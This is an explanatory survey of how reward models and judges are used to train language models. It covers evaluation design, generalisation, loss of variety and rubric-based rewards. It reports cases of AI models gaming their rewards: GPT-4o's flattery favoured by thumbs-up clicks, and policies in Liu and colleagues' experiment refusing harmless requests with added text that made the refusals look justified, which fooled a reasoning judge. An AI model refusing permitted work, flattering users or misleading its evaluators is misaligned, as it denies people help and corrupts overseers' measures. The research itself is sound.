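The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model scores better both in training and in the test. The expert testers relied on their own impressions and did notice a possible problem. Because OpenAI published no figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the clicks and how much from the rest of the update.

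OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let such concerns block a release even when A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

### Crowd workers, experts and model judges

Crowd workers can supply many comparisons quickly, but it is hard to know how carefully they make them. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for the explanation presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer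 is a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

This result shows that a plausible written explanation is poor evidence of a careful choice. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because real projects don't swap the answers, and the participants may have had good reasons for their original choices, which they could no longer see beside the alternative. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu puts agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators at 63%.

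For summaries, training seems to matter more than credentials, since the labellers hired by Stiennon and colleagues learned to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Expertise matters more when a labeller needs special knowledge to see a mistake, but experts still need enough time to check. In Wen and colleagues' study, experienced programmers could run each program and write their own tests, but still accepted nearly half of the optimised model's wrong programs.

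Language models are the cheapest judges, but they have faults too. Several results in the preceding sections rely on them, including the comparison of DPO with PPO and the open replication of the Reddit work. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, a term that covers both reward models and language models used as evaluators, on pairs of answers built to isolate one superficial feature at a time. The models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The rate should be lower on ordinary pairs, because these were designed to expose biases, but an optimised policy tends to produce the features that such biases reward.

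Wu also tested whether fifteen language models would keep their verdicts when challenged. When told calmly that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When explicitly pressured to change its verdict, the median model did so 91% of the time. Some models also relied on their own written reasons to identify which answer they had chosen. When the record contained only DeepSeek-R1's choice, without its reasoning, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

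These weaknesses matter less in a typical evaluation, which asks the judge for one verdict and does not argue with it. Many of the fifteen models were also small, or old by 2026, so newer ones may do better. A more lasting problem is that the judge, like a synthetic gold reward, may share the reward model's biases. Before relying on a model judge, developers should compare its verdicts with trained people's on texts from the optimised policy. Agreement on the supervised model's texts isn't enough, because they contain less of what the policy has learned to exploit.

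### Designing a sound evaluation

A sound evaluation shows labellers two texts for the same prompt in random order, without revealing which system wrote which. Order can matter more than people realise. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Showing some pairs of texts twice, with the order reversed, measures both this effect and the labeller's consistency.

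Both systems should have the same length limit, and the results should include the win rate before and after correcting for length, since neither is enough alone.

Labellers also need time to read the source. A QuALITY passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That is five times as long as Wen's labellers had. If it is too expensive to give every labeller enough time to read the full source, developers can remove the time limit for a random part of the sample. If the policy's advantage shrinks in that part, its win rate in the main test is probably due partly to labellers rushing.

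The people who supplied the training comparisons should not be the only judges of the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned what those labellers reward. New labellers from the same company may take the same shortcuts, so some judgements should come from people with different training, such as the researchers or subject specialists. There should also be enough labellers that a few unusual ones can't decide the result.

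Finally, labellers should check the facts as a separate task from choosing the better text. For each summary, they can mark the statements that the source does not support. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe or correct a summary's problems, partly because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both are real.

Developers can test how well labellers catch mistakes by planting errors, such as a changed date, in some of the summaries. Suppose labellers catch 90 of 100 planted errors in the supervised model's summaries but only 60 of 100 in the optimised policy's. The policy's style is then making errors harder to see, and labellers need to check its summaries against the source more slowly before its win rate can be trusted. Even if labellers caught every planted error, they might still miss the policy's own mistakes, which may be harder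 to spot than a changed date.

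## Does the training carry over to new texts and tasks?

Stiennon's reward models and policies were trained on Reddit posts, most of them about relationships. To be useful on other material, the reward model must still score the better of two texts higher, and the policy must still produce good text. One can succeed without the other, so researchers test them separately.

### Does the reward model still judge well?

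Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, written by a supervised model trained on news. They report that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). They report 62.4% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the appendix gives it 64.8% and lists 62.4% as the score for always choosing the longer summary, so the 62.4% reported for the model is probably a mistake.

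The table compares these results with those for Reddit summaries by a supervised model of the same size.

| What predicts a labeller's choice | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| Choosing the higher ROUGE score | 56.9% | 55.2% |

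The larger reward model did about as well as another labeller on both kinds of text, although the labellers' figure for news has a standard error of more than four points. But the model's lead over the length rule shrank from 13 points to four on news, so a known bias towards long summaries could explain much of its success there.

The reward model and labellers agreed on news summaries more often than a shared preference for length would explain. The reward model chose the longer summary 64.7% of the time, and labellers chose it 62.4% of the time. If this preference were all they had in common, they would agree on about 54% of pairs (0.647 × 0.624 + 0.353 × 0.376). They agreed on 66.5%, so the reward model's scores must also reflect other qualities that labellers valued.

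Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a newer reward model on Stiennon's Reddit comparisons, starting from Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. It predicted 75.8% of labellers' choices on unseen Reddit pairs and 71.6% on news pairs. Kirk and colleagues consider this near-perfect transfer, because labellers also agree less often on news (about 66%, against 70% on Reddit). That is plausible, but the reward model exceeded both agreement rates, so they are only a rough guide to the best possible accuracy.

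These tests changed the source material but kept the task the same. They also used summaries written by ordinary supervised models, which are much easier to score than the strange text a policy produces when it has been optimised too far against the reward model.

### Does the policy still write well?

Stiennon and colleagues had their Reddit-trained policies summarise news articles without any further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

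| Model | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion parameters | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, supervised on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |

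The model trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored slightly lower at summarizing news than the pretrained model, which had only a few example summaries in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on the same Reddit posts raised the score by 0.84, to within 0.15 of the score of a same-size model trained on news.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because the summaries differed in length. The policy had learned to write Reddit summaries of at most 48 tokens, so its news summaries were little more than half as long as the news-trained model's. A longer summary can cover more of the article, and labellers' overall ratings closely followed coverage. Among the news-trained model's summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.37 points higher. At that rate, shortening them to 175 characters would lower their average rating to about 4.94, below the policy's 5.25.

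The opposite calculation is much less reliable. Among the policy's own summaries, those with 100 extra characters scored 0.87 higher on average. At that rate, the policy would score 6.34 at 300 characters, well above T5. But the lengths of its summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 300 is far outside the range used to estimate the rate. The policy was probably the better summariser at equal length, but the experiment doesn't show that it could write good summaries of 300 characters.

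One article in the study is about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The policy's summary, which scored 5, states this in one sentence. The news-trained model's summary, which scored 4, describes who built the robots, what they were made of and what they cost, but doesn't mention the firm or the event. The human-written reference also omits them, which suggests that the news-trained model learned this fault from its examples. Matching that model is therefore a fairly modest achievement.

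The smaller policy made more serious mistakes than the larger one. In a summary of an article about a family removed from a flight, it wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". The larger policy correctly attributed that opinion to the airline.

### Reinforcement learning or just a reward model?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning might do better on new material because of that training, or only because a reward model helped choose its outputs. To separate these explanations, Kirk and colleagues compared three systems built from LLaMA: a supervised model, the same model with best-of-16 sampling (where a reward model picks the best of 16 outputs), and a policy trained with PPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each system's summaries with human-written ones.

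Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit and news, followed by the PPO policy and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so the PPO policy kept its lead over the supervised model on new material. The best-of-16 results show that the reward model can provide such a lead without reinforcement learning.

The PPO policy's advantage over the supervised model on news disappeared in a small human evaluation. Two labellers judged summaries of 25 news articles, and each model won 30% of the time against the human-written summaries. On the same articles, GPT-4 gave the PPO policy and the supervised model win rates of 24% and 8% respectively. With so few articles, the labellers could easily have missed a real difference, but their result is a reason not to rely on the size of the gap GPT-4 found. Stiennon's larger human evaluation is better evidence that the optimised policy's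 advantage carries over to news.

Kirk and colleagues also trained models from OPT, Meta's family of open models, on one kind of Reddit post and tested them on another. They did this in three ways: from shorter posts to longer ones, from negative posts to positive ones, and from relationship posts to all others. The researchers scored the results with a separate reward model. At 6.7 billion parameters, the methods ranked in the same order as with LLaMA. Larger PPO policies also lost less performance on the unfamiliar posts than smaller ones did.

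For general instructions, the results depended on how unfamiliar the task was. Kirk and colleagues used models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that trained LLaMA to follow instructions. On requests from other public collections, performance fell by about the same amount for all three systems. On instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance, it fell much less for the PPO policy than for the supervised model. This supports using reinforcement learning when users' requests will differ greatly from the training data, though GPT-4 again judged the responses.

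The cause is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might prepare a model for unfamiliar situations because the model trains on its own texts, while imitation covers only the situations in the human examples. They did not test this.

### New labellers and new instructions

Good results on new texts could still reflect the preferences of a small group of labellers. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by asking people who had supplied none of the training data to compare InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

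Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so two groups could both prefer InstructGPT to it and still disagree about closer choices, such as how much detail an answer should contain. The researchers also measured each group's preferences with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the baseline, which is a harder test of whether the groups' preferences match. They say broader groups of users, and requests on which people disagree, need more study.

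The main evaluation also used prompts from customers who had none in the training data, so its win rates already reflect some transfer to new users. On tasks that were very rare in training, InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The researchers report individual examples rather than a success rate, but these suggest that the model had learned something broader than the tasks its labellers usually saw.

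### Does supervised training just need better data?

Work on reasoning models has produced the slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave the supervised models too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning.

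Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised the average score on the general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, the number produced during reinforcement learning, the supervised model nearly caught up. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts, which may still contain useful steps, made it do about as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning.

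Solutions from the reinforcement-learned model also worked better than those from a larger model, and the best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from the larger one. Supervised training on this mixture beat reinforcement learning on the general tests. The researchers suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare methods for solving a problem. In a theoretical analysis of small, simplified networks, they likewise find that supervised training can match reinforcement learning once its examples cover enough methods.

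This is a good argument against the slogan, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since the best examples came mostly from a model already trained with it. Some of the differences may come from answer formats. Three of the supervised models scored around 1%, worse than guessing, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

Much of this result depends on having checkable answers. A program selected the correct solutions, but people or a reward model would have to select the stories, and a reward model's errors would end up in the supervised data. An exact reward also avoids the overoptimisation that limits training with a learned one. Training on maths improved performance on science questions, but this doesn't show whether training on preferences about summaries would improve stories.

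A fair comparison of training methods on writing tasks has to account for the data each method uses. Kirk's supervised summariser learned from about 117,000 human-written summaries, one per post, while the PPO policy learned from about 192,000 summaries it wrote itself (750 batches of 256), scored by a reward model trained on human comparisons. A fairer test would train the supervised model on a similar number of well-chosen summaries from the policy, in addition to the human-written ones.

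*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalisation error of a policy trained with a learned reward. The proof assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a text's features, and that the data cover those features well enough. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so quadrupling the data halves it. Such guarantees usually concern new examples from the same source as the training data, so this one gives little reassurance about moving from Reddit to news, or from summaries to stories.

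### How much variety is lost?

A policy may write good summaries of new posts but produce almost the same one every time. To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They compared the 16 summaries of each post with one another, and also compared single summaries of different posts.

They used three measures. The first counts distinct words and short phrases as a share of the total, with a correction for length. The second converts each summary $i$ into a list of numbers, $e_i$, that represents its meaning, and then calculates

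$$D = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(e_i, e_j) \text{ over all pairs}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so $D$ is zero if all the summaries have the same representation. The third measure uses a language model to check whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict one another, and counts contradictions as variety. Contradiction is a questionable aim for summaries, because if two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong.

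The table gives the first two measures for the largest OPT models, averaged over the three ways of dividing the Reddit data.

| Measure | Supervised model | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Difference in meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct phrases, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The policy scored 0.07 on distinct phrases, and sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, so it wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts were as varied as the supervised model's. With LLaMA, the policy again lost a lot of variety on the same post, and it also lost a little across different posts. Best-of-16 kept about as much variety across posts as the supervised model or more, so the reward model alone does not explain that small loss.

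Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse". It hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary of an article, but it is a problem for a writer who wants ten different story ideas. Applying best-of-n to the trained policy also gains little, because the texts to choose from are nearly identical.

It is less clear how far these figures apply to longer writing. In their initial tests, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety among the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, work poorly on long answers.

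### Why optimisation narrows the choice

The reward model scores each text separately, so 16 copies of a summary receive the same total reward as 16 different summaries with the same score. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from repeating itself, and its effect is weak at the usual weight. If the policy concentrates on one of 1,000 equally likely texts, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is only 0.35 points of reward.

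The amplification that makes a policy exploit a small length bias also nearly eliminates styles that only a minority of labellers' choices favour. Suppose the starting model writes plain and witty summaries equally often, and labellers prefer the plain one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would also write plain summaries 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it would write about 3,300 plain summaries for every witty one.

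Adjusting the penalty is not a dependable way to restore variety. Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.0 with LLaMA, and higher penalties gave less variety among summaries of the same post and generally worse summaries. The ideal policy moves back towards the starting model as $\beta$ grows, so a larger penalty should have increased variety, but PPO evidently did not reach that policy in these runs.

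Variety can also change before reinforcement learning begins, so *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the problem at the supervised stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the model's predictions for each token from variety in the finished texts, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, a model can have little uncertainty per token and still write two completely different stories, if only the first word is uncertain and each option leads to a different plot. Conversely, a model that is uncertain between synonyms at every step may keep telling the same story in different words.

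### Counting only good texts

Random strings of words would score very well on a measure that counts distinct phrases, so measures of variety are more useful if they ignore texts that nobody would want. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore examines variety and quality together.

Counting only the good outputs can reverse a comparison of variety between two models. Suppose a supervised model writes 100 stories, of which 90 are distinct, and 20% of those 90 are good. It gives a reader 18 different good stories to choose from. An optimised policy produces only 30 distinct stories, but 90% of them are good, so it gives the reader 27.

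The comparison also depends on how many texts the models generate. If each writes 1,000 stories, the supervised model might produce 800 distinct ones and the policy only 60. At the same rates of quality, the supervised model now has 160 distinct good stories and the policy 54. A developer should therefore measure variety at the number of texts that users will see. Someone must also decide which stories are good, and using the training reward model for this would carry its biases into the measurement.

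### Rewarding variety

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains models for variety as well as quality. This could help because GRPO compares each output's score with the average for its group, which can discourage variety. Suppose a policy writes four stories for one prompt. Three are nearly identical and score 2.0, and the fourth is different and scores 1.8. The average is 1.95, so the different story has a negative advantage, and training makes it less probable even though it is almost as good.

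One simple remedy is to multiply each story's score by the fraction of the other stories that differ from it. Each of the three similar stories differs from one of the other three, so its reward falls to 0.67, while the fourth keeps its 1.8 and becomes more probable. If the fourth story were poor, with a score of 0.5, its reward would still be below 0.67, and training would still make it less probable.

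This remedy is flawed with a learned reward because it depends on the unknown constant in each prompt's scores. If that constant were 5 points higher, the similar stories would get 2.33 and the poor one 5.5, so training would encourage the poor story. The developer could avoid this by first converting each score into a predicted win rate against a fixed text for the same prompt, because the constant then cancels. The method also needs a program to decide whether two stories differ, and a policy might satisfy a crude program by changing the characters' names.

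*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) aims for both quality and variety by using mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. Conditioning on a mode generally means giving the policy an extra input, such as a label, so it can learn to write differently for each one. The policy may still produce only one kind of text per label, but developers can get variety by changing the label.

Without such methods, developers can choose the training to suit the task. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be preferable when a system must produce many different texts, as in story generation, even though the texts are worse on average. A developer could also generate varied stories with the supervised model and use the reward model only to discard the poor ones.

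## What changes when the reward model reasons in words or follows a rubric?

The reward models described so far mostly output a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives its verdict, so a person can read its reasons and check them against the text being judged.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) includes typical prompts for such a model, each containing a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. One prompt instructs the model to judge impartially, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the answers' order and length, and explain its judgment. A shorter prompt instructs it to give only the letter of the better answer. In *Think-RM* (2025), the model reasons at length and then either names the better answer or gives a number from −3 to 3. The number's sign shows which answer is better, and its size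 shows by how much.

### Training the judge on comparisons

A capable language model can judge texts without extra training, but its verdicts may differ from people's. To bring them closer, developers train the judge with reinforcement learning, as they would a policy, because the verdict comes at the end of sampled text. For each labelled pair of texts, the judge writes several assessments, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. A program can check this match even when it can't check the quality of the texts.

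This reward does not depend on the model's reasons. If a labeller rejected a summary because of a wrong date, a model that rejects it for being too short still gets full reward. *R-Align* (2026) calls this "spurious correctness" and adds a second model that checks whether the first model's assessment captures the core of a reference explanation.

Written reasons don't always make the verdicts more accurate. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two 27-billion-parameter reward models from DeepSeek, one generative and one scalar, each trained on 237,000 examples. The generative model did better on RewardBench (86.0 against 81.7) but worse on the part of PPE that uses people's choices (64.7 against 68.3). The paper also cites studies in which generative models beat scalar ones trained on the same data, so the advantage seems to depend on the model and the test.

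### Marks for one text, or choices between two

A judge can score each text separately. In one set-up that *RMGAP* (2026) describes, it gives a whole number from 1 to 10. But Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that judges tend to favour certain scores. If eight good stories all get 7, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, get finer-grained rewards by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4.

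Pairwise verdicts avoid the choice of a mark, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every text. Liu and colleagues compare each text in a group of $G$ with all the others and use its win rate as the reward:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other texts that } y_i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

Suppose story A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament within the group and calculates the same rewards from the final ranking. It argues for rankings on the grounds that separate scores are noisy when many answers are similarly good.

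Rankings don't record how much better one answer is than another. The four advantages would be the same whether D was slightly worse than C or complete nonsense. The average reward also stays at one half however much the policy improves, so Liu and colleagues tracked the policy's progress by comparing its answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

Comparing every pair in a group of 8 texts takes 28 judgements, and in a group of 16 it takes 120, while marking each text separately takes only 8 or 16. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long. Song and colleagues describe two schemes from earlier work that need fewer comparisons. One is a knockout tournament, and the other compares each text with a single reference text from the group.

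*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) uses a small set of reference answers, fixed throughout training. The researchers rank these answers in advance and choose them to cover a range of quality. The judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. With ten references, an answer that beats seven gets 0.7, and one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.1.

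Because the references stay fixed, a reward of 0.7 means much the same late in training as early on. But once a policy beats all ten references, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the policy can't learn which answers are better, so the developer needs stronger references. The method did better than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models. People who compared the outputs without knowing their source also preferred the method's, so the improvement was not limited to the automatic judge's scores.

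Song and colleagues train a judge that scores one text at a time but learns from human comparisons. They use about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, leaving out those where the preference was slight. For each pair, the judge writes several assessments of each text, each ending in a score. In one version of the method, the reward for an assessment of the preferred text is the share of the rejected text's scores that are lower than its own. For an assessment of the rejected text, it is the share of the preferred text's scores that are higher. If the preferred text gets 6, 7 and 8 and the rejected one gets 5, 6 and 7, the assessment that gave 8 receives a reward of 1, while the one that gave 6 receives 0.33 because only the 5 is lower.

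On three benchmarks, this judge scored on average 2.8% higher than the best earlier single-text judges and came close to the leading pairwise judges. Song and colleagues also report that it trained better policies than pairwise judges did, using much less compute.

### Who writes a rubric, and how it becomes a score

A rubric replaces the general question of how good a text is with a list of narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and ask a judge whether the answer meets it. The reward is

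$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. In a simpler version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the fixed formula.

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations and a separate rubric for each. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write the rubrics instead, using a reference answer to each question. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, the rubric lists the recommended dose as essential and an explanation of one of the blood measurements as optional.

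To compare ways of writing rubrics, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge during reinforcement learning.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
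| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics raised the score by 12 points over plain marks, but just showing the judge a reference answer raised it by almost 8. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat marking with a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. The importance labels didn't help in another test, where rubrics scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

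GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of the gain could reflect that model's preferences. Rubrics outperformed plain marks by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### A story that meets every criterion

Much of what makes a story good is hard to list in a rubric, unlike the facts in a medical answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter, and the policy writes two stories.

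Story A reads, in full: "Tom kept the lighthouse. A letter came. It felt damp and smelled of salt. His brother was dying and the last boat left at dusk, but nobody else could light the lamp. 'I must choose,' said Tom. He lit the lamp." Story B is tense and well written. The keeper rereads the letter all evening while listening to the boat's engine, and never speaks.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
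|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper receives a letter | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The letter forces a hard choice | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The description uses at least two senses | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| The story includes dialogue | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| The ending does not state a moral | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.92 |

If these are the only two stories in the group, GRPO gives A an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1. The policy learns to write more stories like A.

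The developer could add "the prose is vivid and natural", but this helps only if the judge can recognise such prose, and the rubric was supposed to make such overall judgements unnecessary. Yes-or-no criteria also produce many ties once most stories meet them all. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reduces ties by using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, but here, finer scores for the same five criteria would still leave out most of what makes B better.

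### Learning which criteria matter

A rubric is more useful if its criteria predict which texts people prefer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer for this purpose in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two 8-billion-parameter models. The rubric writer reads only the prompt. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, then comments on each criterion and chooses an answer.

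The rubric writer and the judge first learn to imitate synthetic examples, then take turns training on preference pairs. The judge trains first, while the rubric writer stays fixed. The judge gets a reward for choosing the preferred answer, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion. The judge then stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. A rubric's reward is 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't.

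Training both at once would be unstable, because a change in the judge could make a rubric that succeeded at one step fail at the next. Training the judge first also helps. Reversing the order lowered the average benchmark score from 74.8 to 72.4.

One test question is whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent. The rejected answer discusses armed conflict, and the preferred answer describes thumb wars as harmless fun. One earlier reasoning judge produced confused reasoning and reached no decision, and another chose the answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a firm rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the preferred answer.

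The table compares average scores across a set of reward-model benchmarks.

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM's base model, prompted to write and apply rubrics | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM, a similar system trained only by imitation | 70.1 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 74.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority vote of five judgements | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model | 78.5 |

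*RM-R1* (2025) trains a model to reason before it judges. Rubric-ARM matched the largest version of RM-R1 and took 34 seconds for 100 prompts, compared with 171 to 260 seconds for RM-R1's 7-billion-parameter versions.

The rubric writer sees neither answer, so it can't tailor a criterion to one of them. But its reward depends only on the judge's choice, so it could still learn misleading criteria, such as asking for plenty of detail when longer answers usually win in the data.

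To use Rubric-ARM in reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues have the policy write one baseline answer by always choosing the most probable token, then sample other answers. The judge compares each sampled answer with the baseline twice, once in each order. A sampled answer gets 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gives every sample 0.5, which provides no training signal.

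Training a 7-billion-parameter policy this way raised its score from 33.5 to 56.2 on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general instructions. After a correction for length, the score rose only from 36.2 to 44.8, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain. With RM-R1 as the reward, the corrected score was 42.7.

Xu and colleagues compared Rubric-ARM with Skywork, a scalar reward model, by training policies with one round of DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM led by only one point on AlpacaEval after correcting for length (42.5 against 41.5), but by about nine on Arena-Hard after correcting for style (59.5 against 50.3). Language models judged both tests.

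### When a policy misleads a judge that reasons

High benchmark scores don't show whether a judge stays reliable when a model is trained to score well with it. To test this, Liu and colleagues used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of people as the gold standard. It marked answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. Some judges output a mark directly, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. On unseen answers, the two kinds of 8-billion-parameter judge scored 88 and 89 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect agreement.

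Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason overoptimised. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the judge reasoned, the policy's gold scores kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold standard. In all 100 examples they inspected from one policy, it refused harmless requests and added text that made the refusals seem justified. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions to warn against the trick didn't work. The same policy also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, winning about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons.

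Giving the judge more reasoning is therefore not a reliable defence against overoptimisation. It helped the policy satisfy the gold standard, but satisfying it no longer meant that the answers were good. Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold standard. The judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised.

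Reasoning is also expensive. The policy ran on 32 GPUs and the judge on another 32, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours.

### What people still supply

Song's judge still learns from human comparisons. Rubric-ARM learns from preference pairs in public datasets, but a language model labelled some of them, including those from UltraFeedback.

Gunjal and colleagues did not train their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on comparisons. It applied the criteria using its own judgement, and human knowledge came from the physicians' rubrics and reference answers, some of which experts had written. In Liu's experiment, a model supplied every label, and people had to read the outputs to discover that the high scores were false.

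A method that relies on a model's judgement therefore still needs people to decide what counts as good and to check the results. For stories, a developer could ask experienced readers to revise the criteria and then to compare the policy's stories with the starting model's without seeing the rubric scores.

### What developers use

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote in March 2026 that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback was still the main method for tasks without checkable answers. The reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Liu and colleagues don't break this down by company or task, so their claim doesn't show which reward any particular developer uses for stories or summaries.

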